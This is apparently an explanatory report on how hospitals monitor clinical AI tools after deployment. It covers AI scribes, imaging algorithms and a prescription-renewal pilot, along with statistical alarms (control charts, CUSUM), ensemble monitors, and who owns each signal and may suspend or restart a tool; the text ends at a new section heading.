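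Some hazards came to light without reports or sampled renewals. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards read the list of permitted drugs and publicly questioned several of them, including flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The office's May memorandum proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for other drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. The state has since removed flecainide from the list. A sample of the first few hundred renewals might have contained no flecainide, and so missed a danger that a pharmacist could see by reading the list.

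In August 2026, seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its results so far cover only AI renewals that a doctor checked first. Renewals issued without that check have not yet been measured.

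## Automatic signals and thresholds for action

Reviewers at the illustrative hospital spend 50 hours a month reading 300 of the AI scribe's 10,000 drafts. If the supplier installs a faulty update on the 3rd of the month, the hospital may have no evidence of it until the following month. The software's logs cover every draft on the day it appears, and a computer can easily count things in them, such as how many drafts arrived late or how many words doctors changed. None of these automatic signals directly measures clinically significant errors. Each is a proxy for something the hospital cares about, and each can change for harmless reasons. All figures for this hospital are again invented.

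### Missing outputs, new inputs and new versions

The simplest signal is the number of outputs a tool produces. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built itself. Twice, the weekly count for an algorithm fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description of a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the computer systems had cut off an algorithm that outlines the prostate. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

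A normal count shows that the tool is running, but the results may be wrong or unused. Mayo's routing rules run some algorithms on every suitable scan, whether or not anyone looks at the output.

Late and failed outputs can reveal a mismatch between a tool and the setting where it is used. A Mayo algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. Cook and colleagues compared them all in an annual review and found that the algorithm failed on very large images with thin slices. It often ran for more than an hour before failing.

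A change in inputs, such as a new scanner model or a new group of patients, may mean that a system is working under conditions nobody tested. Mayo's software sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or a setting goes outside its previous range. Many such changes do no harm. A system can also get worse while its inputs look the same, for example if a new treatment changes which patients are likely to fall ill.

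A hospital can treat a version change as a warning and act on it before the new version produces any output. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, British rules have required providers since October 2024 to keep a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version. For a scribe, the hospital could run 100 stored recordings through both versions and have reviewers compare the drafts. Most updates may be harmless. An unchanged version number is only weak reassurance, because the equipment around the tool can also change.

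### The share of cases flagged

The proportion of patients with a disease usually changes slowly, so a sudden change in the share of cases a tool flags suggests that its accuracy has changed. This signal exposed the problem with the breast screening tool. Its monthly recall rate (the share of women it would call back for more tests) rose from 8–13% to 24–39% after an upgrade to the mammography machines, while the first human reader's rate stayed below 8%. The tool was running on stored images from Scottish screening, so it did not affect anyone's care.

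Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and each machine's recall rate jumped on its own upgrade date, which made the cause fairly easy to find. A single chart for the whole programme would have merged the four jumps into a slower rise, so charting each machine or clinic separately is worthwhile.

The remedy was a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. The Royal College of Radiologists writes that this brought the recall rate into line with clinical expectations and kept sensitivity high. That description is generous, since the recall rate was still 13%, against 5.4% for the first human reader. The tool would have flagged 277 of 303 cancers found by screening, compared with 298 under the supplier's original threshold. The original threshold was unusable because it would have recalled nearly half of all women, a figure the College attributes to the upgrade.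 But a chart of recall rates would show the improvement without showing the 21 cancers that the tool no longer flagged.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography tool at 12 NHS screening sites without letting it influence care. They used the tool's recall rate as a planned signal because waiting for cancer diagnoses would have taken too long, and aimed to keep it within two percentage points of the first human reader's.

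| Screening service | First two weeks or so: AI (human) | After the threshold change: AI (human) |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% (3.8%) | 6.7% (4.7%) |
| Service 2 | 12.3% (5.3%) | 10.0% (4.7%) |

The first service narrowly met the target and the second missed it. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, and cancer was more common among the women screened in the second period, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the new threshold.

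A tool's accuracy can decline seriously while the share of cases it flags stays steady. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 90 of these and 45 normal scans. If it later flags only 70 of the bleeds but 65 normal scans, it still flags 135 scans in total.

### Editing and overrides

The amount of editing is a proxy for the quality of a scribe's drafts. If doctors usually change 9% of the words and suddenly change 20%, the drafts have probably got worse. But many edits have other purposes. In the 200 notes that *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined, clinicians often shortened, moved or removed social details, such as a patient's transport problems. Guo and colleagues note that editing also varies by specialty and by doctor, so the average may change just because a new clinic starts using the scribe.

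Less editing may mean that drafts are better or that doctors are less attentive. Better drafts can also make doctors less attentive, and a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues that a scribe that is right 95% of the time encourages them to skim. The hospital can tell which explanation is right by checking its sample of signed notes. If doctors edit less and errors in signed notes stay at 0.4%, there is little reason to worry, but if those errors rise, doctors are probably reading less carefully. The time between opening and signing a draft is another clue. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, so a doctor who signs a long note within five seconds has almost certainly not read it.

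Sorting edits by reason makes the signal more specific. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) splits the changes in a note into separate edits, each with a single reason, and uses a language model to label them, for example as a factual error or an omission. A chart of factual corrections would exclude most changes of style, but it would also miss every error the doctor failed to correct.

Overrides, such as dismissed alerts and rejected results, suggest that a tool is wrong or unhelpful, but they can also have causes outside the tool. Radiologists at Mayo often reject an algorithm's result because the scan was too noisy. Acceptances can be just as misleading. One week, responses to an algorithm that measures body composition rose far above normal because a new user was responding to its results by mistake and wanted those of a different algorithm.

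An alert that prompts effective treatment can look like a false alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If staff respond with fluids and the patient's pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked. The more effective the software is, the faster its accuracy will appear to decline. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give an unbiased measure of its accuracy, but that would be hard to justify ethically once the hospital believed the alerts were useful.

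### Disagreement between AI and clinicians

A rise in disagreement suggests that either the AI or the clinicians are making more errors. A fall may mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have started to defer to it. The measure also depends on how people record disagreement. If a radiologist has to accept or reject all of a tool's findings on an X-ray as a set, a tool that reports more findings will be rejected more often, even if each finding is equally reliable.

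The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example of a trigger for a tool that detects collapsed lungs. If disagreement rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor all such detections more closely until it understands the cause. This response is sensible, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases in each audit, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 11. With 1,000 cases in each, the interval would be a rise of 3 to 7 points. A department should therefore set a minimum number of cases along with the trigger.

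### A control chart for the error rate

Every signal varies by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Feng and colleagues distinguish common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which results from an unexpected change. A control chart plots a signal over time and marks the limits within which common-cause variation should usually stay, and a point outside those limits triggers an alarm.

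The illustrative hospital can use such a chart for the error rate in its monthly random sample, which is still its best measure of safety. The upper limit is conventionally three standard errors above the baseline rate *p*, for a sample of *n* drafts:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a baseline error rate of 2% and 300 reviews, the limit is about 4.4%, or 13.3 errors, so 14 errors trigger the alarm. If the true error rate is still 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 25 years.

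If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the average sample will contain 12 errors, still below the limit. The count has roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching 14 in any month. The alarm therefore takes about three months on average, and has a one-in-ten chance of not sounding within six. In three months, the scribe would make 600 more errors than usual. If doctors still caught 80% of them, 120 extra errors would enter the record.

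A control chart only detects change. An AI scribe with a steady error rate of 10% would stay within its control limits indefinitely, so the hospital also needs a maximum acceptable error rate that does not depend on past performance.

### Adding up the bad months

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can give an earlier alarm because it adds up the excess errors from several slightly bad months. Each month, the hospital subtracts 9 from the number of errors in the sample and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. Nine is halfway between the 6 errors expected at the baseline rate and the 12 expected if the rate doubles.

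Suppose reviewers find 11 errors in one month and 12 in the next. The control chart does not alarm because neither count reaches 14. The CUSUM total rises to 2 and then to 5, which triggers its alarm in the second month. A single month with 14 errors would also trigger the CUSUM alarm.

The table shows average times to an alarm with 300 reviews a month.

| Chart | False alarm, true rate 2% | True rate rises to 3% | True rate rises to 4% |
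|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, alarm at 14 errors | 25 years | 14 months | 3.2 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at a total of 5 | 17 years | 7 months | 2.3 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at a total of 3 | 4 years | 4 months | 1.7 months |

The CUSUM helps most with small increases, which a control chart may miss for more than a year. Lowering its alarm value to 3 shortens the delay further but makes false alarms about four times as frequent. One false alarm every four years is easy to tolerate from a single chart, but a hospital with 50 such charts would get about one a month, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

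### Stanford's ensemble monitor

Charts reveal a problem only after many cases, but a radiologist also wants to know whether to trust the result for the current scan. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for tools that detect bleeding inside the skull. The monitor runs five separate models on the same CT scan and counts how many agree with the tool. It works with commercial products because it needs only the tool's final answer.

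The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans. For one commercial tool, the results were as follows.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagrees | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the tool on 454 of its 592 errors (77%). But if every disagreement produced a warning, about two-thirds of the warnings would be false. The monitor therefore uses stricter thresholds. It advises less confidence in a reported bleed if no more than two models agree with the tool, and in a report of no bleed only if none agree.

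The value of these warnings depends on how common bleeds are. If 5% of patients have one, many of the tool's positive results are wrong, and warnings could improve accuracy among positive results by an estimated 38% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Nearly all negative results are already right, so the estimated relative gain there is only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. Both estimates assume that radiologists correct the errors they are warned about, which can't be tested on stored scans.

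The 138 errors on which all five models agreed with the tool are the most worrying, because the monitor would have signalled to the radiologist that the wrong result deserved more confidence. Most of these scans showed very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that performance differed by gender, age and racial group. A hospital could also chart the level of agreement over time to detect a decline in the tool's performance, but the paper proposes this use without testing it.

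### FAMOS in simulation and in hospital

The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), from the British company Newton's Tree, combines several signals. It processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested it at two NHS trusts by running two commercial tools on stored chest X-rays. Some of them work for the company.

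The input monitor marked 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust as unusual, and most of the marked images had real problems, such as poor positioning. The count itself is of little use because the researchers set the cutoff so that roughly that share of images would exceed it.

For each finding that a tool could report, the service also ran CUSUM charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, after allowing for age and sex. The researchers set each chart to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm. There were four alarms, including one for too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. Some may have been due to chance. If the two tools could report 40 findings between them (an invented number), two charts for each would produce about four false alarms.

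Four clinicians at each trust also accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the tools was steady at one trust and rose at the other, from about 70% to 83% in the fitted model. The rise could reflect automation bias or justified trust, and Luis and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish the two because nobody established which results were right.

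*Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, an article by the company's chief executive on the Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust website, describes a hospital pilot and reports that one site showed more automation bias, which is a stronger claim than the simulation supports. The pilot may overlap with the simulation, since both accounts describe a 20-second delay before results appear on the dashboard and clinicians reviewing the tools' results at intervals. The article gives no error rates and no example of an alarm that changed how a hospital used a tool. FAMOS has therefore shown that a hospital can collect these signals, but its effect on patient safety is still unknown.

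The platform used in the simulation kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so they lost its input and CUSUM results. A hospital should retain monitoring data at least until it has investigated any alarm.

### From a closer look to withdrawal

A hospital should require more evidence for actions that would cause more work or disruption if the alarm were false. One unusual signal is enough to justify reviewing 20 drafts, which takes little time, but taking a tool away from every doctor requires much stronger evidence.

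| Response | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look closer | One signal crosses its threshold | A department reviews the X-rays on which its AI tool and radiologists disagreed |
| Sample more | The first look finds no harmless explanation | The illustrative hospital reviews another 300 drafts |
| Restrict use | The errors belong to an identifiable group of cases | Mayo stopped sending very large images to its artery algorithm |
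| Pause | The tool is probably doing more harm than its absence would, and no restriction would contain the problem | The illustrative hospital switches off the scribe after confirming that its error rate has doubled |
| Withdraw | A fix fails when retested, or a better alternative exists | Mayo retired its prostate algorithm because another model could do the same work |

Sampling more outputs is often the best response to a control chart alarm. Suppose the scribe's error rate doubles in one month out of 50. An alarm would then have about a two in three chance of reflecting a doubling that month. The hospital could review another 300 drafts within a week. Nine or more errors in those drafts would raise the probability of a genuine doubling above 90%, while fewer than nine would lower it to about 25%.

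Restricting use keeps most of a tool's benefit, provided that staff know where the limits are and somebody covers the excluded cases.

### When one event is enough

Some events should trigger action whatever the error rate. Suppose the scribe changes 10 units of insulin to 100, the doctor signs the note, and a ward gives the patient the higher dose. The note has only a 3% chance of being in that month's sample. Even if it is, the error count might rise only from 6 to 7, well within the control limits.

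One such event in 10,000 notes is compatible with a long-run average of more than five a month, so the hospital cannot assume it was a one-off. On the same day, staff should save the recording and the draft, search other recent drafts for unusually high insulin doses, and run the recording through the scribe again several times. Until they understand the cause, the scribe should leave insulin doses blank for the doctor to fill in. If the supplier cannot set this up and the error could recur at any visit, the hospital should pause the scribe.

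The same response makes sense if the doctor corrected the dose before signing, because the next doctor might not notice the error. A severe outcome alone is a weaker reason to pause, because patients also come to harm when a tool works correctly.

### The harm of pausing

Pausing a useful tool can harm patients too. When Mayo's artery algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Clinicians in Nairobi made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with an AI tool that checked their decisions, so switching it off would probably have led to more errors.

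When deciding whether to pause the scribe, the hospital should compare errors made with it to those doctors would make without it. In a normal month at the illustrative hospital, 40 errors enter the record, and this would rise to 80 if the scribe's error rate doubled. If doctors writing notes unaided would make 60 errors, pausing would reduce errors on average only if the probability of a genuine doubling was above 50%. If they would make only 45, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. The hospital therefore needs to review a sample of notes written without the scribe, ideally before it introduces the software.

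This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out the time a scribe saves. A hospital might reasonably pause the scribe sooner if its errors were more dangerous than the doctors' own, or later if clinics would have to cancel appointments. The hospital should plan for a pause, because doctors who have relied on a scribe for two years may struggle to write a full day's notes without one.

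A pause also stops new outputs, which the hospital needs to check whether a fix has worked. The hospital can avoid this by running the corrected scribe in shadow mode, with patients' consent. The person with authority to pause the tool can then restart it based on a new sample instead of the supplier's assurance.

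## Who owns each signal

If reviewers at the illustrative hospital find 14 errors in a month's sample, the control chart raises an alarm, but the AI scribe keeps drafting notes until a person stops it. Each monitoring signal therefore needs a signal owner, who must look at it and act when it crosses its threshold. All figures, job titles and rules for this hospital are invented.

A signal has an owner if the arrangement passes four tests.

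- One named person holds the job. "The informatics team" does not count.
- That person has a schedule for looking, such as every Monday.
- A written threshold obliges the person to act.
- The person can take the necessary action, or has a direct line to somebody who can.

Suppose an analyst plots the scribe's error rate every month and emails the chart to a shared mailbox. The signal has a named person and a schedule, but no threshold and nobody with the power to act. A month with 14 errors would appear as a slightly higher point, and few people would open the chart to see it.

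The owner of a signal is accountable for acting on it, even if other people do the monitoring. Joyce and colleagues distinguish the people responsible for tasks such as reviewing monitoring results from those accountable for the final safety decisions. At the illustrative hospital, clinicians read the 300 sampled notes and an analyst counts the errors, but the head of clinical audit is accountable for the result. If the clinicians finish only 150 notes in a busy month, she has to find more hours or tell the medical director that the figure is unreliable. Any number of people can share the reading, but if two people share the duty to act, each can reasonably assume that the other has done so.

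### Why a committee is not an owner

In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2024 national survey of American hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, such as sepsis scores, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their tools after launch, but only 58% did so for most or all of them. Another 18% answered "don't know". The person who knew most about each hospital's health IT was supposed to fill in the survey, so the signals at hospitals that answered "don't know" probably have no owners.

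Hospitals may monitor their AI tools less than these figures suggest. About half of the hospitals responded, and their answers were self-reported. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), the question concerned the proportion of tools that a hospital had monitored, so one check a year might count. The answers also exclude AI scribes. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of hospitals used AI to document visits by 2025, but it does not cover monitoring.

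In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body or person as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common answer, from 66%, was a special committee or task force. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison supports having several groups with different jobs, but it is a poor argument for making them all accountable for the same job.

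A committee is good at approving thresholds, settling disputes and checking that owners have done their work, but it fails as an owner because no member has to look at the signal between meetings. If the scribe's error rate doubles, 40 extra errors enter the record each month. An alarm that arrives the day after a quarterly meeting could wait three months, allowing 120 extra errors to accumulate. An owner who acts within a week limits the number to about nine.

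Making "all users" responsible for a signal leaves it without an owner. Doctors should report what they notice, but 415 of the 470 scribe users at UCSF never left a comment, and none of them had been assigned to do so.

### Duke, British radiology and the NHS

Duke Health gives each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Joyce and colleagues recommend more generally that one person know the clinical work and another know the software. They say a hospital needs the second person even for a tool it has bought, and that a separate governance team should oversee both people, preferably without including either.

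Duke's process for a suspected AI event starts with the AI flag on its ordinary safety report. Suppose a doctor flags a wrong dose in an AI scribe's note. A clinical reviewer and a central monitor, both from AI governance, join the usual safety review and look for the cause with the tool's two owners. The reviewer records the severity, the cause and the potential harm, even if someone caught the error in time. The owners then fix the problem. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance, who also have dashboards of event rates by tool, place and severity.

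This arrangement separates the people who know the tool best from those who judge how bad the event was. One of the white paper's authors works in Duke's governance programme. The paper gives no figures for how many events the process has handled or how quickly. The process depends on somebody filing a report, so Duke still needs owners for signals that nobody reports, such as a drop in the number of outputs.

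Bryan Health, another American health system, has put more work into deciding which tools to adopt. Five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law, quality and data, each assess a proposed tool with 12 questions. The assessment includes who will own the tool in daily operation. In March 2026 Bryan Health was still defining how it would oversee tools after deployment, and a careful review before adoption does not give anyone a reason to check a tool a year later.

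The Royal College of Radiologists recommends that British imaging departments make one person responsible for monitoring, and that this person regularly update the clinical director. The College leaves the schedule and most thresholds to local protocols, so a department that appoints someone but writes no protocol still lacks a monitoring schedule and most of its thresholds.

The College also tells departments to use existing clinical risk processes such as DCB0160, an NHS standard for organisations in England that deploy health software. DCB0160 requires a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer oversees the hazard log, which lists what could go wrong with the software and what the organisation has done about it. The log is a natural place to record that an imaging tool cannot read children's scans. However, one officer may cover dozens of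 systems, and the standard sets no schedule or threshold for an AI tool's error rate, so the officer is better suited to checking that every signal has an owner than to owning them all.

### What regulators and accreditors require

The table summarises the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Rules | Manufacturer or supplier | Hospital | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No direct duties | Set up AI governance, monitor tools in proportion to their risk, and report problems | Voluntary guidance from September 2025 |
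| Device and radiation rules in Great Britain | Follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths | Keep a register of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation | Surveillance rules in force since 16 June 2025, register since 1 October 2024 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in medical devices | Monitor the system after sale and design it so that people can override or stop it | Assign competent people with authority to oversee it, and suspend it if it poses a risk | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

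The American guidance has influence because the Joint Commission accredits hospitals. But the guidance cannot bind a software company, so a hospital has to write the supplier's part into the contract. Federal law adds little about who inside a hospital should watch a tool. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes several agencies that each cover part of the subject, with none responsible for a tool throughout its life. It lists unclear accountability among four main gaps. In its *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA asks for ideas on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, but the document sets no policy.

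In Britain, the manufacturer is legally responsible for surveillance, but this does not replace the hospital's own reporting. The Royal College of Radiologists wants departments to report adverse incidents to the regulator whether or not the supplier is involved. A supplier can compare many hospitals but seldom has the hospital's evidence of what happened to the patient.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in medical devices start in August 2028, a year later than planned, because a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Manufacturers already have surveillance duties under the older device law. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) reports that the amendment also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where device law protects patients equally well. A hospital planning for 2028 should therefore expect further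 changes.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a signal owner, because the hospital's overseers must have authority. But it may not cover an AI scribe. Khan and Saeed explain that a language model used for administration may be subject only to transparency duties, but becomes a regulated device if it gives advice about a particular patient. A hospital can satisfy any of these rules even if nobody checks the scribe's editing rate.

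### An ownership table for the scribe

The illustrative hospital assigns its signals as follows. The working copy has a name and telephone number beside each job title.

| Signal | Owner | Deputy | Schedule | Threshold | First action | Who can switch the scribe off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Patient safety manager | Senior safety nurse | Every working day | One error that caused or could cause serious harm | Save the recording and draft, and search for similar errors | Patient safety manager |
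| In-app feedback | Clinical informatics nurse | Scribe trainer | Every working day | One serious error, or three similar comments in a week | Read the drafts and telephone the patient safety manager about serious errors | Patient safety manager |
| Sampled error rate | Head of clinical audit | Senior audit clinician | Monthly | 14 errors in 300 drafts, or a CUSUM total of 5 | Review another 300 drafts within a week | Medical director |
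| Editing rate | Lead doctor for the scribe | Doctor from another specialty | Weekly | Under 5% or over 15% of words changed in any clinic | Read 20 drafts beside their signed notes | Medical director |
| Technical failures | IT service manager | On-call engineer | Automatic alerts at all hours | Ten visits without a draft in one day | Warn the clinics and call the supplier | IT service manager or on-call engineer |
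| Vendor updates | Applications manager | Applications specialist | At every notice, plus a weekly test | A new version or an unexplained change in the test | Compare old and new drafts of 100 recordings | Applications manager |
| Differences between patient groups | Health equity lead | Audit analyst | Quarterly | 12 errors in 300 notes from one group | Look for a shared cause | Medical director |

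The patient safety manager owns incident reports because she already reads them every day and a single event can require action. Doctors' feedback goes to a nurse instead because most of it will be about style. If doctors comment as often as they did at UCSF, the nurse will receive about 93 comments a month, or four or five each working day, few enough to read them all.

The head of clinical audit owns the sampled error rate because she has the reviewers and gains nothing if the scribe succeeds. The lead doctor owns the editing rate because interpreting it requires knowledge of the clinics. For example, the lead doctor can tell that edits rose in cardiology because a new consultant likes long notes, which would take an auditor a week to find out. IT owns technical failures because it is the only department in the table with staff on duty overnight. The applications manager owns updates because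 the supplier sends its notices to him.

Error rates in specific patient groups need their own owner because they are hard to see in the other signals. If 5% of visits use an interpreter, a monthly sample of 300 notes contains about 15 from those visits. A quarter's samples contain 45, with perhaps one error, so the chart would show almost nothing even if the scribe made errors twice as often for these patients. The equity lead therefore needs a separate sample of 300 notes from interpreted visits each quarter, which takes another 50 hours to review. At an error rate of 2%, that sample would contain 12 or more errors by chance in about one of every 50 quarters. At 4%, it would do so in slightly more than half of quarters.

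Each signal has a deputy who covers when its owner is on leave. Without a deputy, a daily signal would go unchecked for about a tenth of the year if its owner took five weeks off.

### Who can switch it off, and who can switch it on again

Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that before health systems introduce a tool, they should decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of authority: to override the tool in one case, to suspend it across a unit, and to bring it back. At the illustrative hospital, any doctor can delete a draft and write the note unaided. The people in the last column of the table can suspend the scribe for everybody, but only the medical director can end a suspension or extend it beyond 72 hours.

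A short, needless suspension of the scribe does little harm, so it is reasonable to let several people suspend it, even though a nervous manager could switch it off for no good reason. The scribe drafts about 1,000 notes in 72 hours. If doctors leave 60 errors in 10,000 notes unaided and 40 with the scribe, a needless 72-hour suspension adds about two errors. Leaving the scribe on for the same period with a doubled error rate also adds about two, compared with unaided notes. If the fault is a tenfold insulin dose, waiting until Monday for the medical director could do far more harm.

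Restarting the scribe can wait for evidence, so one person, the director, can take the time to decide. The director should not be someone who promoted the scribe, and should see a new sample of drafts before agreeing to restart it.

A written protocol may fail the first time somebody needs it. Health Data Management suggests testing it with drills and incident reviews. The hospital could hold a drill on a Saturday evening and have the on-call engineer find the switch, tell the clinics and reach the medical director. Doctors also need to be able to work without the tool. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

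### Where ownership breaks down

A supplier may change its model without telling anyone, and the version number on the screen may stay the same. The applications manager runs a weekly test to detect such changes. Each week the software drafts notes from the same 100 recordings, and a computer checks the doses against those the hospital already knows, as well as the length and layout of the drafts. Because drafts vary from run to run, the manager compares each result with several earlier weeks. The test will catch software that has begun to drop units from doses, but it could easily miss a subtle rise in omissions, which only the monthly sample can show.

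A contract that requires the supplier to announce changes is the better protection. Khan and Saeed note that the company selling a medical tool may itself depend on another company's general-purpose model, and may be unable to make that company provide documentation. Before signing, the hospital should ask whether its supplier would know about a change. If not, the hospital will have only the weekly test to alert it.

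When an owner leaves, alerts usually go to a closed email account, and the silence looks like a sign that nothing is wrong. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to reassign accountability when staff change jobs, but this depends on someone remembering to do it. At the illustrative hospital, the deputy takes over on the day the owner leaves, and the personnel department cannot close the owner's account until the register lists a new owner. Sending every owner a test alert once a quarter would find the gaps this rule misses. The hospital would treat a signal as having no owner if nobody answered its test alert by the next working day, even if the register listed one.

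The person who championed the tool is often the obvious candidate to own its signals. The lead doctor persuaded colleagues to adopt the scribe, trained them and knows its faults better than anyone. But its failure would hurt her reputation, so she may be quick to accept an innocent explanation for a bad month. To keep using her knowledge, the hospital lets her own the editing rate, where most changes have an innocent explanation, but not the sampled error rate or the decision to restart. Utah did the opposite when it let physicians employed by Doctronic judge Doctronic's renewals.

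Disputes between suppliers are harder, because each may honestly believe that its own product works. If the scribe's draft gives a dose of 5 mg but the patient's record shows 10 mg, the scribe company and the record company may each blame the other's product. Hospitals often use AI tools from more than one supplier. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 85% of hospitals with generative AI used a third party's tools and 61% used their record supplier's, so at least 46% used both.

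The hospital can settle most of these disputes if it keeps a copy of what left one system and what arrived in the other. If the scribe sent 5 mg, the fault lies in the transfer or the record. The applications manager owns the problem until there is evidence that a supplier is responsible, and the contracts should require both companies to investigate together. In the meantime, the hospital can stop the scribe from sending doses to the record. It should never delay that decision until the dispute is settled, because patients are at risk whichever company is right.

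### One model behind twenty tools

Hospitals increasingly run many tools on the same language model, such as tools that draft visit notes, summarise hospital stays and write discharge instructions. If twenty tools each have their own owner, twenty people may each see a small part of the same fault.

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring tools by capability, grouping those that use the same model for the same kind of work, such as summarising. In their hypothetical example, three summarising tools each sometimes omit information. No single tool has enough omissions to raise concern, but the combined reports show that omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and shortening the input fixes all three tools.

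Suppose the illustrative hospital runs twenty tools on one model and reviews 50 outputs from each every month, with a normal error rate of 2%. Under the usual three-standard-error rule, a single tool's chart triggers an alert at 4 errors, and a chart pooling all 1,000 reviews triggers one at 34.

| What goes wrong | Chance of an alarm that month on an affected tool's own chart | Chance of an alarm that month on the combined chart |
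|---|---|---|
| The error rate doubles in all twenty tools | 14% | 85% |
| The error rate rises to 10% in one tool | 75% | About 3% |

When the shared model gets worse, two or three of the twenty separate charts will probably raise an alarm, and each owner may look for a local cause. In a normal month there is about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a problem. The combined chart shows a decline in the shared model much more clearly. But it can barely detect a fault in one tool, such as a badly written template, because the nineteen healthy tools dilute the errors. A hospital needs both, and it can draw them from the same reviews.

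Each kind of chart needs an owner. A central owner watches the summarising capability and can suspend the model for every tool that uses it, while each tool's owner can suspend only that tool. Kellogg and colleagues also want hospitals to decide in advance who must diagnose the cause and whom to inform when a model goes offline. They acknowledge that central monitoring responds more slowly to the needs of individual departments. The same fix may also not work for every tool, which adds to the workload. They expect separate monitoring to continue for very risky uses, such as treatment recommendations that no clinician checks.

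Scout, a language model system built by Duke's innovation institute, answers questions about a patient's record and lets staff save their instructions as reusable tasks. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), all from that institute, counted 752 saved tasks that staff had used 15,322 times. The clinicians who owned a task for drafting discharge summaries found during testing that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The wrong totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot them. No wrong dose reached a patient's chart. The central team first corrected that task, then added the correction to Scout's general instructions, which protected every user.

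Duke asks for more evidence as more people use a saved task. A clinician who writes a task for personal use checks each answer and needs no further approval. For up to about five users, the task must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patients. For up to about twenty users, the local team must evaluate at least 30 runs and send the results to the institute. Wider use requires formal approval and continuing automated checks, and only two tasks had reached that stage.

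Reviewing tasks in proportion to their reach is sensible, because nobody could formally approve all 752. But meeting the early thresholds is weak evidence of safety. If each patient counts once, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of almost 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The logs do more to protect patients, because Scout records every use of a saved task with its answer. If a fault emerges later, the central team can find the users it may have affected.

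### A hospital with no data staff

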